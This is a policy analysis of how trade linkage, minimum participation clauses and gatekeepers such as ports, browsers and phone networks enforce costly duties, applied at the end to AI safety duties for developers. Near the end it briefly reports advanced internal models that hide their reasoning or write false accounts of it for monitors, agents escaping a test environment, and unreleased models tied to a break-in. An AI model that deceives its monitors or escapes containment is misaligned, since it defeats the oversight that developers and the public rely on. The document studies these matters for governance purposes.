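Nordhaus assumed that countries would agree in advance not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) objects that such a promise isn't credible, because fear of retaliation is what keeps tariffs low. It models what happens when outsiders can retaliate.

As in the example above, each of N identical countries can contribute to a common benefit. A country that doesn't contribute keeps α, and each contribution brings every country β. With α = 5 and β = 2, a country gains α − β = 3 by not contributing.

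Each country also trades with every other. Two countries that trade freely each earn b, and two that impose tariffs on each other each earn a smaller amount, c. Members of the linked agreement contribute, trade freely among themselves and impose tariffs on outsiders. Outsiders don't contribute, but they trade freely among themselves and retaliate with tariffs on members.

Take one country and let k be the number of other countries that join. Its payoff is

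- β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − 1 − k) if it joins;
- α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + ck if it stays out.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the net gain from joining:

(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β)

By joining, the country gets free trade with the k members but loses it with the N − 1 − k outsiders. Each of these relationships is worth b − c. It also pays the net cost of contributing, α − β. Joining therefore pays when k is greater than the tipping point:

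(N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

A country that joins gains at most (b − c)(N − 1) in trade, which happens when every other country joins too. If this is less than the net cost of joining, α − β, staying out is always better and the linked game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With five countries and a net cost of 3, that happens when b − c is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the game has two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coordination game, and it is also an assurance game, like the one between the two AI developers.

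They tested two cases, both with N = 5, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0. When free trade is worth 3 per partner (b = 3), the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5. When it is worth only 1, the tipping point is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. A country thus gains by joining if at least three others join in the first case, and if all four others join in the second. Its payoffs are as follows:

| Other countries that join | High trade gains: join | High trade gains: stay out | Low trade gains: join | Low trade gains: stay out |
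|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

A more demanding duty raises the tipping point. If contributing cost 9 instead of 3 in the high-gain case, the tipping point would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, and all five countries would have to join. If it cost more than 12, no number of members would be enough.

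Retaliation greatly reduces the payoff from joining alone. Suppose that when a country imposes a tariff on a partner that doesn't retaliate, the country earns 4 and the partner loses 1. In the high-gain case, a country that joined alone would get 18 and one that stayed out would get 17, so every country would join whatever the others did. If the other four countries retaliate, the lone member gets 2.

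### Why staying out is safer

Every country in the table does best when all five join, but one that joins too early can lose heavily. In the high-gain case, it gets 2 if it joins alone and 17 if it stays out. If it stays out and everyone else joins, it still gets 13.

Suppose a government has no idea what the four others will do and gives each an even chance of joining, so on average two will join. Joining then earns 12 and staying out 15 when trade gains are high, and 8 and 11 when they are low. Staying out earns 3 more in both cases because the gains and losses in trade cancel out, leaving only the cost of contributing. The tipping point is therefore always more than half of the other countries, however valuable trade is. Joining is worthwhile only if the government puts each other country's chance of joining above 62.5% in the high-gain case and above 87.5% in the low-gain case.

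Linkage can leave countries worse off when only some join than when none do. In the high-gain case, if nobody joins, all five countries trade freely with one another and get 17 each. If two join, they get 7 each and the three outsiders get 15 each, an average of 11.8. Without linkage, the same two contributions would have given the five countries an average of 19.

### What a minimum participation clause does

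A treaty can remove much of this risk by binding nobody until enough countries have signed. Such a minimum participation clause has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol. In the high-gain case it would work like this:

1. Each country decides whether to sign, and the treaty sets the minimum at three.
2. If only two sign, the treaty doesn't take effect. The signatories owe nothing and trade continues as before.
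3. If three sign, they must contribute and impose tariffs on the outsiders.
4. Each outsider now gets 14 by staying out and at least 17 by joining, so both join and all five countries get 22.

Signing is therefore safe as long as the clause sets the right minimum. If the minimum were two, the treaty could take effect with two members earning 7 each, and no outsider would want to join. If it were five, any single government could block the treaty, including one that mainly wanted its rivals to do badly.

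The treaty must also bind the three original signatories. While there are only three members, each would get 15 by leaving and 12 by staying. If they can leave at that point, the treaty may collapse before anyone else joins.

### Six hundred students

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on 600 undergraduates at two German universities. They put the students into groups of five, with 20 groups in each of six versions of the game. The students sat at computers, didn't know who else was in their group and couldn't talk to one another. Each had a red card for contributing and a black card for not contributing. The instructions didn't mention trade or public goods.

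Each group first played five rounds without linkage, in which everyone received the full gains from free trade whatever card they played. The group then voted on whether to play the linked game for the next five rounds, and repeated the vote three times. After every round, the students saw what the others had played.

In one version, a single vote was enough to impose the linked game on the whole group, and everyone could still play either card. In another, linkage required three votes out of five when trade gains were high and four when they were low. If the vote passed, those who had voted for linkage had to play red for all five rounds. This second rule works like a minimum participation clause.

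| Trade gains | Votes needed for linkage | Groups that tried it | Result | Average payoff of all 20 groups in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | one | 19 of 20 | 15 succeeded, 4 failed | 20.9 |
| High | three, binding | 19 of 20 | almost all succeeded | 21.5 |
| Low | one | 20 of 20 | fewer than half succeeded | 11.8 |
| Low | four, binding | 15 of 20 | all 15 succeeded | 13.1 |

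The highest possible average payoffs were 22 when gains from trade were high and 14 when they were low. Over the whole experiment, the binding rule led to higher payoffs when gains were low, but made no significant difference when they were high. Among the worst-performing quarter of groups in each version, those under the binding rule did better at both levels of gains.

Groups started using linkage sooner under the one-vote rule. When trade gains were low, all 20 groups tried it at the first vote, compared with eight under the binding rule. But on average they earned 10.8 per round, less than the 11.3 they had earned without linkage. Even when gains were high, members of groups that used linkage after the first one-vote ballot contributed 85% of the time, compared with 37% in groups that didn't. The groups with linkage still earned no more than the others, because a few missing contributions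 had lost them the benefit.

Groups rarely recovered from such failures. In 15 of 18 cases under the one-vote rule, they either failed again or gave up on linkage. Groups that had voted against linkage under the binding rule often tried it later.

In theory, nobody could lose by voting for linkage under the binding rule, yet some students did not vote for it. Barrett and Dannenberg think the students' expectations explain why. With high trade gains and no linkage, a student who expected two others to contribute could free ride and earn 21, only 1 less than the best linked result. Students who never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same with or without linkage, while those who played it at least once expected a difference. But the researchers asked about expectations after the game, so the students' experience may have shaped their answers.

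The remaining version of the game required a majority but let those who had voted for linkage play either card. It did no better than the one-vote rule and worse than the binding rule. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that linkage succeeded only with a majority and a commitment by that majority. The vote showed which students supported linkage but didn't guarantee that they would contribute.

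### From students to governments

The students earned four cents per token. Over the 20 rounds in which linkage was possible, the difference between everyone joining and nobody joining was about €4 per student. A government that misjudges a trade conflict can damage whole industries, so it may be much slower to try linkage than a student. It also answers to voters and lobbies, which the experiment left out.

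Some features of the experiment made cooperation harder than it would be for governments. Students could only infer one another's intentions from votes and cards, whereas diplomats can talk for years before deciding and can ask what would persuade a reluctant country to join.

Other features of the experiment made cooperation easier. The computer forced students who had voted for linkage to keep their word, whereas a government can break a treaty or withdraw from it, usually after giving a year's notice. Barrett and Dannenberg defend their assumption by arguing that international law requires countries to honour treaties in force, but that legal duty is a weaker constraint than a computer that accepts only a red card. Everyone could also see every card, so nobody could pretend to contribute.

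In the experiment, a group whose attempt at linkage failed could vote to return to the original game, where free trade was guaranteed. Real tariffs, however, may outlast the dispute that caused them. The researchers avoid calling the laboratory failures "trade wars" because they had assumed that trade cooperation would continue without linkage.

All five students in a group also had the same payoffs. Real countries have different payoffs, and the country that would lose the most from a duty may be the one whose participation matters most. If contributing cost one of the five countries in the high-gain case 13 instead of 3, it would stay out even if the other four joined. Those four would lose their free trade with it, and the treaty could have wide membership without covering the main source of the problem.

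The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often governments would succeed. The comparison between the rules is more informative, since all the groups faced the same artificial conditions. Students who could see the payoffs and had passed a test on the instructions still often failed to coordinate when nobody was bound. Governments would have to estimate those payoffs and might disagree about them.

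The students also couldn't make the duty easier, because each red card meant a full contribution. Treaty negotiators who are one signature short of the minimum can reach it by weakening the treaty until another country agrees to sign. An experiment that let groups vote on the size of the contribution as well as on linkage could test how often they would choose a smaller contribution.

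## Which useful schemes in other fields have come to carry heavy duties?

Shipowners, chemical makers, website certifiers and telephone companies have faced a version of the choice that Barrett and Dannenberg gave their students, with far more money at stake. Each wanted something that others could refuse them, such as entry to a port or a place in a market, and it came with a burdensome duty. Some of these duties became routine, but others did not, including a few that the law clearly required.

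### Oil tankers and their ballast

An empty oil tanker needs ballast to sail safely. Until the 1950s crews filled some of the cargo tanks with sea water for this purpose and washed out the rest. Oil clinging to the tanks mixed with the water, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the residue at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more a year, and such discharges put about twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did.

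MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, has two kinds of rule to reduce the oil that tankers discharge at sea. Discharge limits restrict what a captain may pump out. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge must leave no visible trace. Further out, it may not exceed 60 litres of oil per mile, and the total for a voyage may not exceed 1/15,000 of the tanker's cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, that total is 6.7 tons, about a sixtieth of the usual 400 tons. Equipment rules require large new tankers to have separate ballast tanks that never hold oil, and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Older tankers needed only one of the two.

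The discharge limits looked cheaper than requiring separate ballast tanks. The tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies supported the limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment.

Many captains broke the discharge limits. In the 1970s the oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the permitted amount on average. Independent owners, who carried other people's oil and so gained less by saving it, exceeded the limits by considerably more. But nearly all owners installed the equipment. By the end of 1991, 94% of large tankers built before 1980 had at least one of the two systems, and 98% of those built after 1982 had both. Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), attributes this difference in compliance to the design of the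 rules, since both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period and gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat.

One difference was how easily anyone could see a breach. To enforce the limits at sea, a patrol had to find a slick and connect it to a ship. If the ship was outside the coastal zone, only the country whose flag it flew could prosecute. Inspectors at loading ports had one simple test, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue on the way. But they worked for oil-exporting countries, which wanted the ship loaded quickly and had often suffered none of the pollution.

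An inspector in any port, or earlier in the shipyard, can see whether a tanker is missing its ballast tanks. MARPOL also let ports detain a ship that lacked the required equipment. A detained tanker earns nothing and may miss its next cargo, which can cost the owner much more than a fine.

Few owners got as far as an inspection, because they needed other people's approval first. Classification societies are private organisations that check a ship's design and construction and then survey it regularly. Many governments also let them issue the pollution certificates that MARPOL requires. Insurers and cargo owners generally avoid a ship that a reputable society won't approve. An owner who wanted to save the $5 million therefore had to find a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer willing to cooperate, and would still have had a ship that ports could detain. All of them already checked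 ships for their own reasons, so governments had to spend little on new enforcement.

Once the tanks were installed, a captain had almost nothing to gain by misusing them. Mitchell writes that the equipment rules "prevented violations rather than merely deterring them".

### The ozone treaty's closed market

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 initially required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. These chemicals were very useful, being cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. American goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year and relied on more than $128 billion of installed equipment, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

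Members wanted to keep buying the chemicals during the transition and to keep selling goods to one another. The treaty closed both kinds of trade to outsiders in stages, unless an outsider could show that it was following the rules anyway:

- From January 1990 members could not import the main CFCs, or halons (used in fire extinguishers), from outsiders.
- From January 1993 they could not export these chemicals to outsiders either.
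- A list that took effect in May 1992 gave members a year to ban imports of outsiders' refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and other products containing the chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put strong pressure on South Korea to join. The country made 36% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mostly made with CFC solvents, and the treaty required members to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs, even if none remained in the product. South Korea joined in 1992.

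The following year, members decided against that ban. Their technical panel had found that CFC solvents used to make electronics left no detectable trace, and that testing other goods for residues would cost far more than it was worth. The threat of the ban had helped to bring in South Korea before anyone established that customs officers couldn't enforce it.

The threat wasn't enough for India and China, which had huge domestic markets. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until 1990, when the rich members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. They set aside $160 million for 1991–93, and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet the deadlines. The OECD concludes that the money brought in India and China, and that the trade ban then made joining the best choice for nearly every other country,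 because the market outside had become so small. In terms of the previous section's model, rich countries paid to reach the tipping point.

The Montreal Protocol started with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and had universal membership by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether countries influenced one another. In the model, joining becomes more attractive over time, and each government decides in every period whether to join. Ratifications speed up if one country's membership makes joining more valuable for others, and slow down if it lets others free ride. The estimates for the protocol indicate that some countries' adoption led others to adopt. This result depends on the model, since countries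 might also ratify at about the same time because they all heard the same alarming news about the ozone layer or received the same offer of money.

Members of the Montreal Protocol made its duties much heavier after joining. They replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with an almost complete phase-out in rich countries by the end of 1995, and added other chemicals to the treaty. A country that didn't ratify an amendment was treated as a non-member for trade in the chemicals that amendment added, so the trade ban gave countries a reason to ratify each extension. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements and finds that provisions restricting economic activity are associated with more amendments. The provisions may not cause the amendments, because governments may put them in treaties they already intend to build on.

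Between 1986 and 1994, the combined consumption of the main CFCs and halons in the United States, the European Union and Japan fell by 93%. Consumption nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India, which their longer deadlines allowed. Worldwide, production and consumption had fallen by about 60% by 1993.

Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than industry had predicted, and some electronics companies saved money by redesigning production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* finds that the treaty itself increased research on alternatives, so it may be part of the reason that complying became easy. Companies had a reason to develop substitutes once they knew the market for CFCs was closing.

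### Public logs for website certificates

Before a browser opens a secure connection to a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any site, so a careless authority endangers even websites that have never dealt with it.

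In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for well-known sites, including Google's. Someone used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google learned of it only after an Iranian user reported a browser warning, because nobody had a list of the certificates that authorities had issued. DigiCert, another certificate authority, traces the origin of public certificate logs to this attack.

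Certificate Transparency, a system that Google's engineers then developed, supplies that list. It works broadly as follows:

1. The authority sends the details of a new certificate to several public logs, run by different organisations.
2. Each log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
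4. A visitor's browser looks for timestamps from logs it recognises, and refuses the certificate if they are missing.
5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for, and browser makers check whether authorities are following their rules.

A log must not be able to delete an embarrassing entry unnoticed, so it calculates a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Altering any old entry would change that final fingerprint, so anyone who kept an earlier one can detect the alteration. Proving that the log contains a particular certificate also takes little computation. In a log of a million certificates, about 20 fingerprints are enough, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

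An authority had little reason of its own to join. Logging mainly protects website owners, and it exposes the authority's mistakes to everyone. In 2017 it was still optional for most authorities, so the logs were incomplete, as The SSL Store's *Chrome Delays Certificate Transparency Requirement to 2018* (2017) pointed out. Google used its Chrome browser to change this in three stages, which Google's *Certificate Transparency* sets out:

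| New certificates covered | Start | What happened to an unlogged certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Extended validation, for which the authority checks a company's legal identity | January 2015 | It lost its special status, but visitors saw no warning |
| All those from Symantec | June 2016 | Chrome rejected it |
| All those from any publicly trusted authority | After 30 April 2018 | Chrome rejected it |

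Google singled out Symantec because it had found through the logs in 2015 that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. After further problems, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates altogether, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

Chrome began enforcing the last stage in the summer of 2018, six months later than Google had planned, according to *Certificate Transparency Compliance Monitoring* (Ristić, 2018). Apple introduced a similar rule that October. By then certificate authorities were complying without resistance. DigiCert had been logging every new public certificate since February, and it warned customers that visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate would see a full-page warning (DigiCert, 2018). An authority that refused to log would have lost its customers, because website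 owners whose visitors saw such a warning would have bought certificates elsewhere.

Google also risked losing users to other browsers if Chrome suddenly blocked thousands of ordinary websites. The mild penalty in 2015 and the long notice before 2018 gave certificate authorities time to adapt, so Chrome could refuse unlogged certificates without blocking many sites.

The logs now contain billions of certificates. People can find a false one there only after an authority has issued it, and only if they are looking. Submitting a certificate takes very little effort, so the duty is heavy mainly for authorities that make serious mistakes, such as Symantec, which lost a business partly because of it.

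### Signed calls from unknown numbers

Internet telephony lets a fraudster display almost any number on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for signed caller identification, is meant to prevent this. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes the method. The caller's phone company signs the call and grades it A if the company knows both the customer and that the customer has a right to the number, B if it knows only the customer, and C if it can vouch for neither. The signature travels with the call through any companies in between, and the receiving company can use it to decide whether to block or label the call.

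Phone companies want other companies to accept their calls, which gives them a reason to use the call-signing system that Congress ordered in 2019. They must also know their customers and grade them honestly. An industry body can withdraw a company's permission to sign, so in theory a company that vouches for fraudsters loses its access to the network.

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of phone companies. This was a record, about five years after companies began introducing the signing system. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for phone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the largest companies was signed in 2025, compared with only 17.5% between smaller ones.

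Many signatures disappear on the way because the system works only on internet-based networks. If 80% of connections between companies preserved signatures, a call that crossed three of them would arrive signed 51% of the time (0.8³). As with Content Credentials on social media, a missing signature is weak evidence about the sender, and the receiving company can't block every unsigned call without blocking many legitimate ones. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some companies deliberately sent calls over old connections to hide who had signed them.

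It is harder to say whether illegal calls fell. According to the FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025*, Americans' complaints about automated calls, or robocalls, fell from 3.43 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.10 million in 2024, then rose to 1.60 million in 2025, still less than half the 2021 figure. The number of calls changed much less. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports that about half of these were telemarketing or suspected scams, and that the total for the previous twelve months was the lowest since September 2022. Better blocking, lawsuits against fraudsters and people giving up on complaining could all have reduced complaints, so signatures can account for only part of the decline, if any.

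The signatures carry some information. In August 2026, 1.6% of calls graded A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those graded C. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A dishonest company can give its own customers an A. A fraudster can also rent a real number, in which case even an accurate signature shows only that the number is genuine.

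Other phone companies could refuse these calls, and they often know where the calls come from. In one analysis submitted to the FCC, 25 companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. But companies further along the route are paid to carry traffic, and the FCC believes the hope of revenue discourages some of them from making even basic checks. Consumer advocates described how other companies kept accepting scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco after repeated investigations had traced such calls to it. In its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), STI-GA, the industry body that controls permission to sign, links many of that year's removals and additions of companies to orders from the FCC and others.

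In May 2026 the FCC proposed to make companies investigate the owners, finances and history of any provider whose calls they accept. The proposal would also bar them from accepting unsigned internet calls. The FCC's database of voice providers then listed nearly 10,900 companies.

### What the gatekeepers could see and what they stood to lose

The table compares the conditions under which each duty operated. It lists the tanker rules separately because one succeeded and the other failed.

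| Duty | Part of the thing traded? | Breach visible at the gate? | Did gatekeepers suffer from breaches? | How many had to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment | Yes, built into the ship | Yes | Ports near polluted coasts did | A few major ports, insurers and classification societies |
| Tanker discharge limits | No | Rarely | Loading ports mostly didn't | Many flag states and loading ports |
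| Giving up CFCs | Yes, for the chemicals and products containing them | Yes, but not for goods merely made with them | Each country suffered a small share | The main markets first, then nearly all |
| Logging certificates | Yes, the timestamps are in the certificate | Yes, automatically | Yes, through their users | One browser maker, then two |
| Signing calls honestly | Only loosely, since signatures get lost | A missing signature is visible, but a false grade isn't | Mostly not, and some earned money from them | Thousands of phone companies |

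Visibility has the best evidence because two of the cases allow a comparison in which much else stays the same. The same tankers visited the same ports under both MARPOL rules, and owners complied with the one that inspectors could check there. The members of the Montreal Protocol banned refrigerators that contained CFCs, but gave up on banning electronics that were only made using them. They also gave up on banning imported crops grown with methyl bromide, a pesticide, because verifying whether a farmer had used it was practically impossible.

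The gatekeeper also has to see either the duty itself or something that can't exist without it. A ballast tank is the equipment the rule requires. A certificate authority can't get a timestamp from a log without disclosing the certificate. But an A grade on a phone call is only the phone company's own statement that it has done its duty, which it can make without doing anything.

Whether a cheat needs every gatekeeper or just one matters more than how many gatekeepers there are. A tanker owner wants to be able to sail to every major port and can't add ballast tanks for a single voyage, so one large country that detains ships without them can influence how shipyards build ships. Similarly, a website needs to work in every popular browser. But a fraudster needs only one route to the victim's phone. If 99 phone companies refuse the fraudster's calls and one accepts them, the refusals achieve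 very little and that company gets all the business.

Harm to the gatekeeper from breaches is harder to separate from the other factors. Google had an obvious interest in stopping false certificates for its own sites. Countries that had restricted CFCs also had a commercial reason to keep out cheap refrigerators from outsiders, which would have undercut their own manufacturers, so they had more reason to refuse them than their small share of the ozone damage suggests. Classification societies didn't suffer from oil on beaches, but they checked the tanks because governments and insurers relied on their certificates, and a society known for approving bad ships would have lost that trust.

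Four cases are too few to rank these conditions, and they are not a fair sample of attempts to attach duties to useful schemes, because three of them are well known partly because they worked. None of the successful duties stopped a whole industry from doing its main business. Tankers still carried oil, certificate authorities still sold certificates, and large chemical companies could sell the substitutes for CFCs. A duty that permanently removed a company's most profitable product would be a much harder test.

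### Did law and powerful countries do the work?

A sceptic could argue that these duties held because somebody powerful insisted on them. Shipping states accepted separate ballast tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for even costlier double hulls. South Korea needed to keep its American and European customers. Google made the world's most popular browser, so it could set terms for certificate authorities almost alone. Mitchell (1994) explains the reduction in tanker discharges partly in this way, because operators had few incentives of their own to keep the sea clean and success depended on using differences between states to build rules that "coerced compliance".

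None of these duties was strictly self-enforcing. Shipowners did not start wanting separate ballast tanks when other ships got them. All four schemes relied on access benefits.

Still, powerful governments also supported the discharge limits, but captains ignored them. American law requires phone companies, with some exceptions, to sign calls on their internet networks, yet barely more than half of calls arrive signed. No general law made certificate authorities use public logs, but they almost always do. Legal force and power alone therefore can't explain the pattern. They had much more effect where a gatekeeper could see a breach and immediately refuse the ship, the chemical or the certificate.

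Law helped most when it gave gatekeepers the right to refuse. Detaining a foreign ship interferes with another country's property, but MARPOL made it lawful for ports to do so over missing equipment. The Montreal Protocol also required its members to refuse trade, so none had to worry about losing the business to the others.

Power also had limits, most clearly with India and China. The United States and Europe could threaten an exporter such as South Korea, but India and China had enough customers at home to stay outside the treaty and keep using CFCs. Rich countries had to pay them to join, and agreed on about $1.3 billion for the treaty's fund for 1991–99, including the $80 million for India and China.

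## Which AI safety duties could be carried this way?

Tanker owners and certificate authorities accepted burdensome duties because a gatekeeper could detect violations and was willing to turn violators away. These two conditions also help sort the duties that governments might want AI developers to take on. From least to most burdensome, a developer might have to publish its test results, report incidents by a deadline, admit outside testers, secure its models' weights against theft, and stop a training run that looks dangerous.

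| Duty | What a developer gains by breach | Can outsiders see the breach? | Scheme that could carry the duty | Who would refuse access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Hides results that would put off buyers or delay a release | A missing result, yes; a selective one, rarely | Shared test formats, tied to purchasing | Public buyers and companies that build on the model | Likely, but honesty needs outside checks |
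| Reporting incidents by a deadline | Avoids lawsuits and investigations | Only if a victim or employee speaks up | Market access, with alert exchanges for routine reports | Market regulators, and the operators of the exchanges | Partly, mainly when outsiders are hurt |
| Admitting outside testers | Avoids delay, awkward findings and the risk of leaks | A refusal, yes; limited access, less easily | Registration or certification | Market regulators and large buyers | Likely for models on sale |
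| Securing weights | Saves money and speeds up research | Only to an inspector, or after a theft | Supply of chips and cloud computing | Exporting governments and cloud companies | Partly |
| Stopping a training run | Keeps a lead that may be worth more than its current sales | Yes for a large run, if inspectors can enter the data centre | Supply of chips, under a treaty | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries together | Not by any existing scheme |

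A more burdensome duty isn't always harder to attach to a scheme. Admitting testers is a greater burden on a developer than sending an incident report, but a gatekeeper can tell much more easily whether the developer has admitted testers than whether it has reported an incident.

### Why the verdicts differ

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers keep standard documentation on each model for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and to companies that build products on them. Those companies also have reason to insist on test results, since their customers will complain if the model fails. They can see when a result is missing, but they can't tell whether the developer published only its best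 run.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that test results also depend on choices that developers don't have to disclose, including what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers what to choose. A developer could still give a misleading reason for stopping early, but others would notice if it gave no reason.

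Incident deadlines have a different weakness: a developer that investigates slowly can report late without missing them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU code's 15-day limit for serious harm runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. A regulator that has to ask for the number can't easily tell who has failed to report. Removal from the European market would also be such a drastic penalty for a late report that few developers would expect it, so fines are the more believable threat.

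Of the five duties, outside testing is the most like the tankers' ballast tanks, because testers know when a developer has turned them away. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models and request corrections. Martino Lena adds that Hungary wants to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. However, the Commission may lack the capacity to use its testing powers fully. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

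Testers can miss dangers even when the developer cooperates. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI Security Institute's view that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. The models themselves may make this worse. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), people familiar with the companies' work describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for whoever is monitoring them. A scheme could therefore secure access for testers and still provide less safety than it appears to.

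Developers have some incentive to secure their model weights, but not enough. Suppose better security costs a developer 8 a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer 40, the improvement is worth only 3.2 a year to the developer, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also cost everyone else 200, the improvement is worth 19.2 a year in total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

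Outsiders can't see this gap without an inspection, but each new order of chips is an opportunity for one. The United States has already attached security requirements to its chip sales in the Gulf. To apply them to American developers, it would have to threaten to withhold chips from the companies it most wants to succeed.

The duty to stop a training run is easy to confuse with less demanding promises. Stanciuc reports that companies that signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, but a developer can build a switch without agreeing to use it. Developers do sometimes pause for their own reasons. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a test environment. Such a pause benefits the company by letting it fix the problem, but staying stopped while rivals continue would put it at a much greater disadvantage.

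Whether a gatekeeper can enforce a safety duty depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and notes that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't prove it. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety instead. Their rule suits a gatekeeper much better, because the gatekeeper can withhold chips until the evidence arrives. If governments have to prove danger, it must cut off a powerful company on ambiguous evidence. A developer's evidence of safety may be poor, but the gatekeeper can tell when it is missing as easily as it can with a ballast tank.

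### Models that nobody buys

Most of the schemes in the table work through something a developer sells. According to Mills, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

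If a developer keeps a model in-house, buyers have nothing to refuse, but the developer can still profit by using the model for its own research or selling what the model produces. Some of the people Mills interviewed favour a version of this, in which companies sell products for science, mathematics or business but keep the underlying model to themselves. The buyer of a new drug can't tell from the drug how carefully anyone tested the model that designed it. Members of the Montreal Protocol had the same problem with electronics cleaned in CFC solvents.

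Keeping a model in-house doesn't contain the danger either. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but a slower release doesn't by itself limit what a company does with a model before releasing it.

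A gatekeeper could respond by attaching the duty to the company instead of the product. For example, the EU could admit a developer's public models only if testers could also examine its internal ones. Suppose the developer earns 40 a year in markets with this condition, and unsupervised use of its internal model is worth 25 a year more to it than supervised use. It would then accept the testers. But if the model improved until unsupervised use was worth 60 a year more, the developer would do better to leave those markets. The incentive to comply therefore weakens as internal models become more powerful, which is when governments would most need developers to comply.

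The gatekeeper also has to know that the model exists. It could learn this from chip suppliers, cloud companies, employees, or the notices that the EU requires for large training runs, which can arrive long before a release.

Of the five duties, incident reporting extends most naturally to internal models, because a victim outside the company can expose a failure to report. The developer also has more reason of its own to protect an unreleased model, since it is more valuable to a thief. Publication has the least support, because no customer is waiting for the results.

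### Promises that depend on rivals

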